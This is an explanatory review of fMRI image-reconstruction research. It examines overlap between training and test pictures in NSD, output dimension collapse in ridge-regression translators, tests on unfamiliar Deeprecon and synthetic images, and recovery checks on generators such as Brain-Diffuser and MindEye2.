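
### How closely NSD's test pictures match its training pictures

In a critique published as a preprint in 2024 and in a journal in 2025, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the training and test pictures in NSD. They took each picture's CLIP text features, averaged over its five captions, and plotted them with UMAP, a program that places similar lists of numbers close together on a flat map. The map showed about 40 clusters, each of which could be described by a single word, such as "airplane", "giraffe" or "tennis". The test pictures fell largely into the same clusters as the training pictures. On a similar map of Deeprecon, the two sets overlapped less.

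The number 40 is a count by eye. UMAP's settings affect how tightly it packs points together, and Shirakawa and colleagues used the settings that its guide recommends for finding clusters, though the default settings gave a similar result. The map also shows only what captions mention. Two photographs in the tennis cluster may differ in the number of players, the camera angle and the colour of the court, so NSD contains more variety than the count of 40 reflects. But the features that captions mention are the ones that steer a text-guided system, and for those features almost every test picture has close relatives in the training set, as one would expect from a random draw from a pool built around 80 object categories.

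In a second comparison, Shirakawa and colleagues compared the pictures themselves. For each NSD test picture, they searched the training set for the closest matches using DreamSim, a similarity measure designed to agree with people's judgements of which pictures look alike. The matches they show share the test picture's subject and much of its layout. NSD's makers had already searched the pool for duplicates, so these are different photographs that happen to look alike, as photographs of airliners or surfers often do. In the same search on Deeprecon, the closest training pictures looked substantially different from the test pictures.

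This second result matters more than the map because it means a system could get even the composition right by recalling a training picture. However, Shirakawa and colleagues present it through examples and don't report how many test pictures have a near-match. The comparison with Deeprecon is also uneven, because the search covered 8,859 training pictures in NSD but only 1,200 in Deeprecon. The best match from the larger set will usually be closer, even if the categories overlap equally. Finally, a near-match in the training set shows that recall could have produced a good reconstruction, but doesn't establish that it did.

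NSD is not the only dataset with this problem. Shirakawa and colleagues also found that many test frames in the films Nishimoto and colleagues used in 2011 were nearly identical to training frames, probably because neighbouring moments of the same video were split between the two sets. They add that the motion features used in that study showed no unusual clustering. They raise the same concern about a study that reconstructed music from brain activity, in which the 540 pieces came from ten genres and all ten appeared in both training and testing.

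### The same systems on Deeprecon

A system that relies on familiar types of scene should do worse on test pictures of new types. Shirakawa and colleagues tested this on the two systems they call text-guided, Takagi and Nishimoto's and Brain-Diffuser. They first reran both on NSD, along with their own group's older method, iCNN. They reproduced Brain-Diffuser's published results. Takagi and Nishimoto's system did slightly worse than in the original paper but still got the content right, and iCNN captured the main structure of the objects.

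They then retrained all three on Deeprecon, where the test photographs come from categories absent from the training set. The text-guided systems need captions, which Deeprecon lacked, so the researchers paid online workers to write five for each training picture. Both systems still produced realistic pictures, but the pictures resembled the originals much less than on NSD. When tested on plain coloured shapes, which neither system had trained on, they produced realistic scenes largely unrelated to the shapes. iCNN's reconstructions of both photographs and shapes remained recognisable.

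The preprint supports this comparison with sample pictures from one person in each dataset and gives no scores. A few samples are fairly persuasive evidence of the failure on shapes, since a realistic scene is plainly a bad reconstruction of a coloured square. They are weaker evidence for the photographs of new categories, where the question is how much worse the systems became. Shen and colleagues' 2019 study scored iCNN on Deeprecon, but those scores cannot show how large the gap between the methods is.

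Including iCNN makes the experiment stronger than a simple failure to replicate, because it rules out poor scans as the sole explanation for the result. All three methods used the same scans, and iCNN recovered the shapes from them. The scans must therefore have contained information about the shapes that the text-guided systems did not reproduce in their images.

### What else changed with the dataset

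The drop in quality could also come from Deeprecon's smaller training set or weaker scanner. Deeprecon does have the advantage that its test scans are averaged over 20 or more showings of each photograph or shape, compared with at most three in NSD. But a translator fitted on 1,200 pictures may fail on any new picture, even one from a category in its training set.

The best evidence for this objection comes from the critics' own laboratory. In *Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse*, Otsuka, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) studied translators that use ridge regression, as both text-guided systems do. These translators can only output weighted sums of the feature lists they were trained on, so some error remains even if the scans are perfect. They calculated this unavoidable error for Deeprecon with 150, 300, 600 and 1,200 training pictures. It shrank as the training set grew but was still large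 at 1,200. It also remained large when they divided the pictures differently, so that the training and test pictures shared categories.

With a training set as small as Deeprecon's, a ridge translator performs poorly even when the categories overlap. Some of the drop that Shirakawa and colleagues saw must therefore come from the small training set, but we can't determine how much from their experiment. The iCNN results don't settle this either, because iCNN chooses a separate set of voxels for each feature and isn't limited to weighted sums of training pictures. A cleaner experiment would stay within NSD, keep the number of training pictures fixed and withhold one cluster at a time, which Shirakawa and colleagues also did for the translator.

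Another objection is that they tested only two systems, both early ones. They acknowledge this and argue that any method evaluated only on NSD could have the same problem. That is a good reason to test later systems, but it isn't evidence that those systems fail. For instance, MindEye's contrastive training may make it less prone to the problem than ridge regression.

One of the criticised teams had previously used a stricter split. *Reconstruction of Perceived Images from fMRI Patterns and Semantic Brain Exploration* (Ozcelik, Choksi and colleagues, 2022) used a dataset with 1,200 training photographs from 150 categories and 50 test photographs from 50 other categories. The five participants saw each training picture once and each test picture 35 times. When Ozcelik and VanRullen switched to NSD for Brain-Diffuser, they had about seven times as many training pictures and an easier test.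 Differences between the two systems' reconstructions therefore reflect both changes, as well as a better generator.

A more basic reply is that generalising to new photographs of familiar kinds is an achievement in itself. Neither I nor the critics dispute this. Shirakawa and colleagues say that most brain decoding is classification and that it has taught researchers a good deal about the brain. They suggest treating text-guided pictures as illustrations of decoded meaning. The overlap between test and training pictures undermines the stronger claim that a method can reconstruct whatever a person sees. Scotti and colleagues did not make that claim for MindEye, which they described as limited to natural scenes like those in COCO.

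### Later tests on unfamiliar pictures

Feng's team at Columbia University has since scored NeuroAdapter, which feeds brain activity directly into Stable Diffusion, on the Deeprecon test. The team writes that, to their knowledge, nobody had scored a diffusion system on Deeprecon before. NeuroAdapter generates several candidate pictures for each scan and keeps the one whose predicted brain activity best matches the scan. The Deeprecon figures below are for eight candidates per scan.

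| Measure | NSD | Deeprecon, new categories | Deeprecon, shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel correlation | 0.124 | 0.093 | 0.062 |
| Pairwise, AlexNet early layer | 84.5% | 79.1% | 63.2% |
| Pairwise, AlexNet later layer | 93.5% | 87.6% | 56.4% |
| Pairwise, Inception | 90.8% | 74.8% | 53.2% |
| Pairwise, CLIP | 91.0% | 81.3% | 50.6% |

The middle column is evidence against the strongest version of the critique. A system that could only sort scans into trained categories might do badly on new categories, but NeuroAdapter scored far above the 50% expected from guessing. Feng and colleagues also point to details that came through, such as the roundness of a coin and the orientation of a musical instrument. Still, each of the 50 test photographs comes from a different category, so a rough guess such as "some kind of animal" would win many of the pairwise comparisons. The drop from NSD is also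 ambiguous, as before, because the training set was smaller and the scanner had a weaker magnet.

With shapes, NeuroAdapter did little better than guessing on most measures. Some colour survived, with pink shapes producing reddish pictures. This agrees with what Shirakawa and colleagues saw in the two older systems. The scores may exaggerate the failure somewhat, because networks trained mostly on photographs and captions may be unreliable for scoring plain shapes. Feng and colleagues also did not score iCNN's Deeprecon pictures in the same way.

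They also report a test with the same people and field strength. NSD-Imagery, an extension of NSD for studying mental imagery, includes trials in which the original eight participants looked at pictures, some of them simple geometric patterns. On these trials, NeuroAdapter scored 70.5% on the CLIP comparison, down from 91.0% on NSD, and MindEye2 scored 65.9%, down from 93.0%. A weaker scanner cannot explain these drops, but the set of candidate pictures also changed, which affects any pairwise score.

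Kendrick Kay and Thomas Naselaris, who helped make NSD, also helped build a companion dataset for tests of this kind, called NSD-synthetic. In *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2025) write that the pictures in large datasets such as NSD usually come from one visual distribution, a small part of what people see in a lifetime. To address this, they scanned NSD's eight participants looking at 284 artificial or specially controlled pictures. These include 112 spiral gratings, 64 patches of coloured noise, 40 single words and a few natural scenes that the researchers turned upside down or reduced to line drawings.

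Gifford and colleagues tested encoding models, which predict brain activity from pictures, and did not attempt reconstructions. Models fitted on NSD predicted responses to the synthetic pictures less well than responses to new NSD pictures, even after the researchers corrected for noise in the scans. On NSD, a network trained with labels predicted activity in higher visual areas better than the same network trained without them, but on NSD-synthetic the network trained without labels did better in both lower and higher areas. If reconstruction systems behave similarly, the one with the best NSD scores may not be the best on other kinds of picture.

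The 2026 published version of *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images* adds that the models failed more the further the test data lay from the training data. Researchers can therefore measure how quickly a system gets worse as that distance grows, instead of asking whether it generalises.

NSD-synthetic is better suited to testing structural guidance than semantic guidance. Most of the useful signal is in early and intermediate visual areas, because gratings and noise do little to drive the areas that respond to objects and scenes. Each picture stayed on screen for two seconds instead of NSD's three, and all the scans come from a single later session, so a drop in performance on NSD-synthetic could partly reflect those differences.

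### Pictures the pretrained networks had already seen

A test photograph that researchers keep out of the translator's training set may still be in the generator's. Developers probably trained CLIP and the diffusion models on internet data that includes COCO. Shirakawa and colleagues warn that the networks may have learned representations tailored to the photographs in NSD's test set, but they do not measure the effect.

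The system cannot learn which photograph a person saw from overlap between the test pictures and the pretraining pictures, because the pretraining used no brain data. But the overlap can help it produce a detailed match from vague information. If a diffusion model has partly memorised a photograph of a particular kitchen, features that roughly match that kitchen might lead the model to reproduce its tiles and window, even though the scan contained no information about either.

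Switching to Deeprecon does not remove the problem, because its photographs come from ImageNet, which was used to train both VGG19 and Brain-Diffuser's VDVAE. Yet Brain-Diffuser did worse on Deeprecon than on NSD, so training a generator on a collection is not enough to produce good reconstructions from it.

Shirakawa and colleagues recommend test pictures that are not on the internet, such as ones the researchers make themselves. New photographs of ordinary scenes would be especially useful. If a system did worse on unpublished photographs of kitchens and tennis courts than on COCO's, with the same people and scanner, the difference would estimate how much pretraining had helped.

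### Auditing and redesigning a split

Current practice varies. *AVID* (2026), which describes a new dataset for decoding mental imagery, states that related descriptions and source images may appear in both its training and test sets. *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025) includes Deeprecon but leaves out its artificial pictures, to match other datasets that have only natural ones. The steps below are one way to work out what a particular split can show.

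1. **Establish what the split separates.** It may keep apart only identical pictures, or also near-duplicates, categories or whole types of image. Look for neighbouring frames of one video on both sides. If a study pools several datasets, look for pictures that they share. Check as well that nobody adjusted the model on the test scans, which some studies have done without using the test pictures.

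2. **Map the training and test pictures together.** Use the features that the system actually predicts, and count how many test pictures fall in clusters that also contain training pictures. Repeat this with other settings, because the number of clusters depends on them.

3. **Search for near-matches.** For every test picture, find the closest training pictures with DreamSim or a similar measure, and report the whole range of similarities along with some examples. When comparing two datasets, search equally large training sets.

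4. **Calculate the error that no scan could remove.** For a ridge translator, Otsuka and colleagues show how to do this from the pictures alone. If y is the feature list of a test picture and yᵢ are those of the training pictures, the smallest possible error is

   min over m of ‖y − Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ‖²

   where the mᵢ are freely chosen weights. A large value means that the translator cannot represent the test picture properly. A small value means that it could, but the reason may be that the training set contains something very similar. Researchers can run this calculation before they scan anyone.

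5. **Compare the system with simple retrieval.** Use the scan to pick an existing photograph, and score that photograph as if it were a reconstruction. Feng and colleagues did this with 1.3 million ImageNet pictures. Retrieval scored 80.2% on the CLIP comparison for NSD, and NeuroAdapter 91.0%, but their pixel correlations were almost the same, at 0.117 and 0.124. Retrieving from NSD's own training pictures would be a more direct test of recall.

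6. **Redesign the split by cluster.** Put each cluster entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Train a second translator on equally many pictures with the clusters mixed, so that a drop in performance can't come from having less data. Check the near-matches again afterwards, because pictures from different clusters can still share a layout.

7. **Add pictures of other kinds.** Include unpublished photographs and simple artificial images, preferably scanned in the same people on the same machine. Report the scores for each kind separately, and plot them against distance from the training set. An average over all the test pictures could hide a complete failure on the unfamiliar ones.

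## Check whether the translator can predict anything new

When a system fails on new kinds of pictures, the fault may lie in the translator, the generator or the scans. For ridge regression, a common translator, a few lines of algebra show which features it can't predict, however good the scan. Shirakawa and colleagues call this limit "output dimension collapse".

### Why ridge predictions are blends

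Ridge regression fits a separate set of voxel weights for each number in an embedding, but the sets are tied together because they all come from the same voxels and the same scans. Fitting them separately therefore doesn't guarantee that the translator can combine features in ways that never occurred in training.

Let each row of X be a training scan and the same row of Y be the features of the picture that evoked it. The weights that minimise the ridge error are

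W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where I is the identity matrix and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a new scan x, the translator predicts

ŷ = Wᵀx = Yᵀ [X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ x] = Σᵢ mᵢyᵢ

The square brackets contain one number, mᵢ, for each training picture, and yᵢ is that picture's feature list. The new scan affects only the mᵢ, which are the same for every feature. So for any scan, the prediction is a weighted sum of the training pictures' feature lists, with the mᵢ as weights. This means it always lies in the set of all such sums, called the span of the training targets.

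Suppose there are three features and two training pictures, with features (1, 0, 0) and (0.9, 0.1, 0). Every possible prediction has the form

m₁(1, 0, 0) + m₂(0.9, 0.1, 0) = (m₁ + 0.9m₂, 0.1m₂, 0)

The third number in the translator's output is zero for any scan. If the person looks at a picture with features (0, 0.2, 1), the translator's closest possible output is (0, 0.2, 0), which it gives when m₁ = −1.8 and m₂ = 2. The squared error is 1, and a perfect scanner would not reduce it.

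The translator did get the second feature right, even though 0.2 is twice the largest value in the training set. A weighted sum can therefore go beyond the training pictures in directions where they differ. But this took large weights of opposite sign, which the ridge penalty shrinks. With noisy scans, predictions tend to stay much closer to the training pictures than the algebra requires.

So the span sets a hard limit on what the translator can predict, and within the span its predictions are pulled towards familiar content. Shirakawa and colleagues call both effects "output dimension collapse". To illustrate them, they simulated training pictures that formed two clusters in a space of 512 features, and fitted a ridge translator to them. When they gave it simulated scans of pictures whose features varied much more widely, its predictions still landed close to the two clusters.

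The hard limit depends only on the training pictures. Otsuka and colleagues point out that it is the same for any person and any recording method, even when people imagine pictures or see illusions.

### Finding the test picture among the training pictures

Shirakawa and colleagues looked for these effects in the scans of NSD's first participant. For each test scan, they correlated the predicted features with the true features of the test picture and with those of all 8,859 training pictures. The translator passed only if the test picture had the highest correlation.

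Brain-Diffuser's predictions of CLIP features passed almost 0% of the time, for both captions and images. iCNN's predictions of VGG19 features did moderately well in the network's intermediate layers. Guessing would pass about 0.01% of the time.

The CLIP result is weaker evidence against the translator than it seems. Many NSD test pictures closely resemble pictures in the training set, and the translator fails if even one of these correlates slightly better with the prediction than the test picture does. A blend of training pictures is also likely to resemble some of the pictures in it. So the result shows that the predicted CLIP features were too imprecise to distinguish a test picture from the most similar training pictures, but they may still have contained more than the type of scene.

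The VGG19 test used the same 8,860 candidates, so its difficulty doesn't explain the gap between the two. But iCNN also chooses voxels separately for each feature, so the better result could come from the features, the translator or both.

### Withholding a whole cluster

Those test pictures were new photographs of familiar kinds. To test new kinds, Shirakawa and colleagues used a program to divide NSD into 40 clusters, based on their map of its caption features. Before testing pictures from one cluster, such as skiing, they removed all of that cluster's pictures from the training set. For comparison, they trained another translator on the same number of pictures with the clusters mixed.

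They scored the predictions by cluster identification, which compares the predicted features with each cluster's average features and picks the closest. Chance is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Accuracy dropped substantially for every cluster when it was withheld, often to 0%. On the map, the predictions moved from the withheld cluster into others.

A score of 0% is worse than guessing, since a translator that picked clusters at random would be right one time in 40. A systematic pull towards trained clusters explains this better than noise alone. Unlike the drop from NSD to Deeprecon, the drop to 0% can't come from a weaker scanner or a smaller training set.

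Shirakawa and colleagues conclude that the CLIP translator works mainly as a classifier, but their results suggest that it does a little more. Its predictions for withheld clusters often scored above 50% in pairwise identification, although it is easy to score well on that measure. If the translator places a skiing photograph among the snowboarders, it fails cluster identification but has still recovered something about snow and people in motion. Anyone repeating the experiment should check which clusters the wrong answers fall into. Shirakawa and colleagues publish this breakdown for all 40 clusters.

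The experiment uses CLIP features. Repeating it with VGG19 features, once with ridge regression and once with iCNN's own translator, would show whether the choice of features or voxels matters more for new content.

### How much variety a training set needs

Shirakawa and colleagues used artificial data to study whether more varied training data would cure the problem. They drew feature lists from randomly placed clusters, multiplied them by a fixed set of weights and added noise to produce simulated scans. They then trained a ridge translator to recover the features and tested it on a cluster absent from the training data. They kept the number of training examples at 500,000 as they changed the variety.

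With few training clusters, the translator identified those clusters perfectly and the new cluster 0% of the time, much as in NSD. As the number of training clusters increased, performance on the new cluster improved until it matched performance on the training clusters.

The hard limit cannot have caused the failures here. Examples varied within each cluster, and half a million of them are enough to span the whole feature space. The likely cause is the pull towards familiar content, which is easiest to see with a single feature. If the feature has variance v across the training pictures and the scan adds noise with variance s, the best linear prediction multiplies the measured deviation from the average by

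v / (v + s)

When s is 1, 90% of the deviation remains if v is 9, but only about 9% remains if v is 0.1. A new kind of picture may differ from the familiar kinds mainly in features that hardly varied during training. If so, the translator removes most of that difference, and the new picture comes out looking like one of the old kinds.

This explanation also fits another of their results. When they made each cluster more spread out without changing the number of clusters, the translator got better at identifying new clusters, until the clusters overlapped too much to tell apart.

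Shirakawa and colleagues found that the number of training clusters the translator needed to identify new clusters more than half the time grew linearly with the number of features. Growth would be roughly linear if the training pictures only had to vary in every direction of the feature space, because the translator could learn each direction and combine them. If the pictures had to fill the space without gaps, the number would grow exponentially, since ten values for each of 20 features already make 10²⁰ combinations.

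That is encouraging, but the simulated conditions are more favorable than real ones. The relation between features and scans is exactly linear, and the training set is more than 50 times as large as one NSD participant's. A linear requirement can also be hard to meet. If all 768 numbers in a single CLIP vector varied independently, it would imply hundreds of clusters, and NSD has about 40. Real features are partly redundant, so the requirement is probably lower, but the simulation doesn't show by how much.

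### How much of the error is unavoidable

Otsuka and colleagues define the data scale as n/d, the number of training examples divided by the number of features to predict. If this ratio is below 1, the predictions can occupy at most n of the d dimensions, even if the training pictures form no clusters.

Brain-Diffuser's image embedding has 257 × 768 = 197,376 numbers, and its training set for one person has 8,859 pictures, so its data scale is about 0.045. For Deeprecon's 1,200 pictures and the roughly one million VGG19 features in Otsuka and colleagues' analysis, it is about 0.001. These ratios overstate the problem because many features rise and fall together. A better measure is the error that no scan could remove. The prediction that comes closest to a test picture with features y is

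ŷ_best = Yᵀ(YYᵀ)⁺Yy

where ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, a substitute for the ordinary inverse that exists for every matrix. Geometrically, ŷ_best is the point in the span closest to y. The calculation is manageable even with a million features, because YYᵀ has only one row and one column per training picture.

The error of any actual prediction then splits exactly in two:

‖ŷ − y‖² = ‖ŷ − ŷ_best‖² + ‖ŷ_best − y‖²

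The first term on the right is the within-subspace error, which better scans or a better fit could reduce. The second is the out-of-subspace error, which a ridge translator can reduce only with different training pictures. In the three-feature example, suppose the translator predicts (0.3, 0.1, 0) for the target (0, 0.2, 1). The total error is 1.10, of which 0.10 is within the subspace and 1 is outside it.

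Otsuka and colleagues applied this to Deeprecon. They used iCNN's VGG19 features but replaced its translator with ridge regression. They turned the features into pictures with Deep Image Prior, an untrained network, because it adds little of its own. Brain-IT's structural branch uses the same network.

Pictures made from the true features were nearly perfect, but those made from the best possible predictions were visibly worse, and they got worse as the training set shrank from 1,200 photographs to 150. None of these pictures involved scans, so neither the scanner nor the participant can explain the drop in quality.

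When the ridge translator was trained on all 1,200 photographs, the out-of-subspace error made up about 70% of its total error on photographs of new categories and about 40% on coloured shapes. Test pictures with more of this unavoidable error also had a larger total error. The pictures made from actual scans were about as blurred as those made from the best possible predictions. The results were similar for all three participants.

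The 70% means that perfect scans could remove at most 30% of the error. It doesn't show that the translator uses its current scans well. In the three-feature example, a translator that predicted (0, 0, 0) for every scan would have an error of 1.04, with 96% of it outside the subspace. Researchers who report this share should also report it for a translator that always predicts the average training picture.

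Brain-Diffuser had an even larger share of unavoidable error on Deeprecon than the VGG19 version. Its pictures from the best possible predictions looked photorealistic but differed from the originals, so part of its failure on that dataset would have occurred even with noiseless scans.

Otsuka and colleagues add that minimizing the error in features does not necessarily produce the most accurate picture. Some features barely affect the generated picture, and some generators can produce a similar picture from quite distorted features. The calculation can show that the translator must lose information, but not how much of the loss a viewer would notice.

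### Choosing voxels separately for each feature

The derivation assumes that every feature is a weighted sum of the same voxels. A sparse translator selects a different, usually small, set of voxels for each feature, so the weights mᵢ can differ between features and predictions can fall outside the span.

Suppose two training pictures have features (1, 1) and (2, 2), and two voxels, A and B, are both 1 for the first picture and 2 for the second. A translator that uses both voxels for both features always predicts two equal numbers. For a new scan with A at 1 and B at 2, it predicts (1.5, 1.5), ignoring the small effect of the penalty. A translator that uses only A for the first feature and only B for the second predicts (1, 2), which is outside the span of the training features.

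But nothing in those two training pictures shows that A belongs with the first feature and B with the second. To find the right pairing, the translator needs more varied pictures or outside knowledge, such as which part of the visual field each voxel responds to. Sparse selection also can't help with the third feature in the earlier example, because that feature was zero in every training picture, so the translator couldn't learn how any voxel relates to it.

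Sparse selection makes sense for the visual cortex because many of its cells respond only to a particular place or pattern. A feature that represents an edge in the upper left, for example, should depend on few voxels. If a feature depends on s out of D voxels, an ideal method needs roughly s × log(D/s) training examples. For 50 relevant voxels out of 15,000, that is about 285 examples, ignoring constant factors, though finding those 50 voxels is difficult in practice.

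Otsuka and colleagues modelled this difficulty with a simple filter that correlates each voxel with the feature across the training set and keeps those that score highest. The filter's hit rate is the proportion of relevant voxels it keeps. Relevant voxels the filter misses act as extra noise, so keeping a random selection doesn't reduce the error. The filter helps when it keeps few voxels and most of them are relevant.

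Their formulas include a quantity that measures how far the relevant voxels stand out from the rest, in standard deviations:

α = √( n / (s(1 + σ²)) )

Here n is the number of training examples, s the number of relevant voxels, and σ the size of the noise relative to the signal. With 1,200 examples, 480 relevant voxels and very little noise (σ = 0.1), α is about 1.6, so the filter finds many of the relevant voxels. If σ rises to 5, α falls to 0.3, and the filter mostly picks irrelevant ones.

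Otsuka and colleagues use σ = 5 as a reference for Deeprecon because the responses to repeated showings of one picture varied about five times as much as the average responses to different pictures. That figure is for single showings, and averaging the five showings of each training picture would lower it to a little over 2 and raise α to about 0.65. Otsuka and colleagues present the link between their theory and real scans as exploratory.

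On real scans, the benefit was small. Otsuka and colleagues compared ridge regression with a sparse translator on the 50 Deeprecon photographs of new categories, using data from one participant. The sparse translator lowered the error modestly for VGG19 features and not at all for CLIP features. They suggest that CLIP spreads information across many numbers, so most of its features depend on more than a handful of voxels. Replacing ridge regression with a sparse translator is therefore unlikely to improve a CLIP-based system much.

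According to Kamitani Lab (2026), "Overcoming Output Dimension Collapse", published in TMLR, shows why sparse mappings make zero-shot reconstruction possible from few examples. The mathematics supports this if the mapping is sparse enough and the noise is low enough, but the Deeprecon results show only a small gain under present conditions.

This leaves unexplained why iCNN, trained only on photographs, reconstructed shapes and letters well for Shen and colleagues. Sparse selection may help more with such pictures than with the photographs Otsuka and colleagues used to measure the gain. Other parts of the method could also be responsible, and Otsuka and colleagues mention its image prior, its rescaling of predicted features, and how it measures the match between features. Rerunning iCNN on shapes and letters with only the translator changed, and scoring the results, would separate these explanations.

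### Where the limit does no harm

Output dimension collapse restricts a translator's output to weighted sums of its training targets. This is a problem only when those sums miss something that matters in the test pictures. A translator trained on (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), for example, can still output any list of three numbers, because every such list is a weighted sum of those targets.

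Miyawaki and colleagues' early experiment, for example, used 440 random training patterns of 100 patches, which gives a data scale of 4.4 if each patch counts as one feature. That many random patterns almost certainly span every possible arrangement of patches, including letters, so even a ridge translator with shared voxels would have faced no hard limit. Their local decoders still helped to separate signal from noise, but the simple features and random training patterns were enough to avoid the limit that systems with huge embeddings face.

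NSD is an intermediate case. Its 8,859 training pictures can probably span the 768 dimensions of any single CLIP vector, but not all 257 vectors together. So the hard limit restricts combinations of patch descriptions more than individual ones, while the pull towards familiar content affects both.

### Nonlinear and multi-subject translators

The proof covers translators that predict all features from the same inputs using ordinary linear regression, ridge regression or partial least squares, a related method that first compresses the voxels. Otsuka and colleagues also prove the result for kernel regression, which compares a new scan with each training scan using a formula that can be nonlinear. Its predictions can depend on the scan in complicated ways, but they are still weighted sums of the training targets, so making a translator nonlinear is not enough to avoid the limitation.

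It is less clear whether the limit applies to deep networks such as MindEye's. Otsuka and colleagues note that it does apply to very wide networks under certain idealised conditions, because these networks then behave like kernel regression. They leave a general analysis of nonlinear translators to future work.

The same algebra covers neural networks whose last layer is linear, if training minimises the squared error with a penalty on that layer's weights. At the optimum, the last layer is a ridge regression on the network's internal units instead of voxels, so its predictions also lie in the span. MindEye is not covered, because it uses contrastive training and then passes its embedding through a diffusion prior. The prior may move a prediction out of the span, though probably towards what is typical of NSD's pictures.

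In their 2024 preprint, Shirakawa and colleagues suggest that nonlinear translators may be more prone to collapse because they fit their training data more closely, but they do not test this. According to Otsuka and colleagues, the 2025 journal version reports collapse-like behaviour in nonlinear translators too.

Kamitani and colleagues explain that researchers have long preferred simpler, linear translators because they are less likely to overfit small datasets. *MIRAGE* (Kneeland, 2025) found that ridge regression consistently outperformed the deep network and diffusion prior from the MindEye systems at reconstructing imagined pictures, and attributed this to the weaker signal in mental imagery. The result shows that a more flexible translator can generalise worse under noisy conditions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of new content.

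Complete systems have also been tested on unfamiliar pictures, though these tests can't separate the translator's effect from the generator's. NeuroAdapter and MindEye2 are both nonlinear, and MindEye2 also shares most of its network between people. Both stayed well above chance on some unfamiliar pictures, so neither was limited to recognising trained categories. But both got much worse as the pictures became less familiar, as we would expect if something like the pull towards familiar content also affects nonlinear translators.

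Combining data from several people can loosen the hard limit, but only if they saw different pictures. NSD's participants saw almost 70,000 different pictures between them, not counting the shared test set. Training on all of these would raise the data scale for an embedding the size of Brain-Diffuser's from 0.045 to about 0.35. In Deeprecon, all three people saw the same 1,200 training pictures, so pooling their scans would reduce noise but add no new targets. NSD's extra pictures still come from the same 80 object categories, so they mostly add variety within those categories.

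The cluster hold-out would test these translators more directly, but it requires care in systems that share data. To test skiing in MindEye2, researchers would have to remove skiing pictures from every participant's training data, not just the target person's. For Brain-IT, they would also have to remove them from the 120,000 COCO photographs with simulated scans. Otherwise the translator could learn about skiing from other participants' scans or from simulated ones.

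## Check whether the generator can return the original image

When Brain-Diffuser added a sea that was not in the original photograph, the picture alone could not show whether the translator or the generator caused the error. Researchers can distinguish the two with a recovery check, in which they give the generator latent features computed from the original photograph instead of the predicted ones and see whether it reproduces the photograph.

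In the notation of *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of methods for reconstructing mental images, a reconstruction is G(h(x)), where x is the brain signal, h the translator and G the generator. If E computes the features of a picture I, the recovery check compares I with

G(E(I))

This expression contains no brain data, so the check needs no scanner. The result is what the system would produce if it read the brain perfectly. If E(I) doesn't record which way a dog is facing, the generator can only get the direction right by chance, and a better scanner or translator won't help.

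The check is most useful with three pictures side by side: the original, the picture recovered from its true features, and the reconstruction from the scan. Differences between the first two come from the features or the generator. If the generator starts from the same random noise both times, differences between the last two come from the scan or the translator.

This check is hard to run on some newer systems. NeuroAdapter has no standard embedding between the scan and the generator, so there are no true features to substitute. After Brain-IT's joint training, the generator's best input for a given photograph may not be the photograph's own embedding.

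### What came back from true features

Shirakawa and colleagues ran the check on iCNN and the two text-guided systems, Takagi and Nishimoto's system and Brain-Diffuser. When given the true features, both text-guided systems produced pictures that had the right content but did not look much like the originals. iCNN's pictures closely resembled the originals.

They then tested each kind of feature in Brain-Diffuser separately. The VDVAE features, which supply the rough picture, produced an image very similar to the original. The CLIP features of the caption and of the photograph, passed through the diffusion model, produced images that differed markedly from it.

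The caption result is unsurprising, because the "true" text features are an average over captions written by five people, and many photographs could have received the same five captions. The VDVAE's success is also expected, because its developers trained it to reproduce its input. The complete system did worse than its VDVAE stage alone, which is more informative. Brain-Diffuser adds so much noise to the rough picture that even a perfect one loses much of its detail, and the diffusion model generates new detail in its place.

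This evidence consists of example pictures without scores, chosen by the group that built iCNN. iCNN also has an advantage in this test because its search compares the output with the target features at every step, which the two diffusion systems never do.

### Ceilings in numbers

*BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of how much brain signal reconstruction systems need, measured ceilings for two systems by running each complete system with true features in place of those predicted from brain activity. Brain-Diffuser reached about 0.7 in pixel correlation, 0.3 in SSIM, 0.75 in DreamSim similarity and 0.88 in CLIP embedding similarity. An exact copy would score 1 on all four measures, and pictures made without any brain signal score well above zero on some of them.

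The other system was a 2023 version of Takagi and Nishimoto's. It turns predicted image features into a written caption and gives Stable Diffusion that caption along with a rough picture. Mayo and colleagues plot its ceilings without listing the values, and describe both systems' ceilings as relatively low.

A picture can have a pixel correlation of 0.7 with the original and still show a different dog. At that score, only about half the variation in pixel values matches, and most of the match comes from large patches of light and dark in the right places. So a correlation of 0.7 is consistent with Shirakawa and colleagues' finding that Brain-Diffuser's pictures did not look like the originals.

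An appendix to *MindEye2* (2024) uses COCO photographs to compare two later combinations of embedding and generator. One is Versatile Diffusion with the CLIP image embedding that Brain-Diffuser and MindEye use. The other is MindEye2's adapted version of Stable Diffusion XL with an embedding from a larger CLIP network.

| True features given to the generator | Pixel correlation | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
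| Brain-Diffuser, all features | about 0.7 | about 0.3 |
| CLIP image embedding only, Versatile Diffusion | 0.266 | 0.055 |
| Larger CLIP image embedding only, adapted Stable Diffusion XL | 0.676 | 0.232 |

The first two rows use the same diffusion model, so most of the gap between them probably comes from Brain-Diffuser's rough picture, although the test photographs differed and Brain-Diffuser also had captions. Given only the image embedding, Versatile Diffusion would score 0.266 even if the embedding were decoded perfectly from the brain. The complete Brain-Diffuser reached 0.305 from one person's scans.

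The third row is evidence against a blanket objection to CLIP features. MindEye2 reports that its generator returns the original almost perfectly. That overstates a pixel correlation of 0.676, but much of the layout clearly came back. MindEye2 changed both the embedding and the generator, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The new embedding has 256 × 1,664 = 425,984 numbers, more than twice as many as the old one. A 480×480 colour picture has 691,200 values, so the embedding is too large to call a summary of the image.

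Pairwise identification would have shown almost no difference. On the CLIP comparison, the old combination scored 99.7% and the new one 99.9%. When the features are perfect, a generator can easily return an image that is closer to the original than to a random photograph, so a recovery check needs measures that compare the output directly with the original.

### Which part is holding the system back

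MindEye2's reconstructions from scans have a pixel correlation of 0.322, less than half of what its generator achieves from true embeddings. Brain-Diffuser's 0.305 is also less than half of its ceiling. Both systems therefore lose much of the image's layout in the scan and the translator, and a better generator alone would not recover it. A recovery check can also locate the source of distortions such as those the MindEye2 team saw in unrefined reconstructions from scans but rarely in those from true embeddings.

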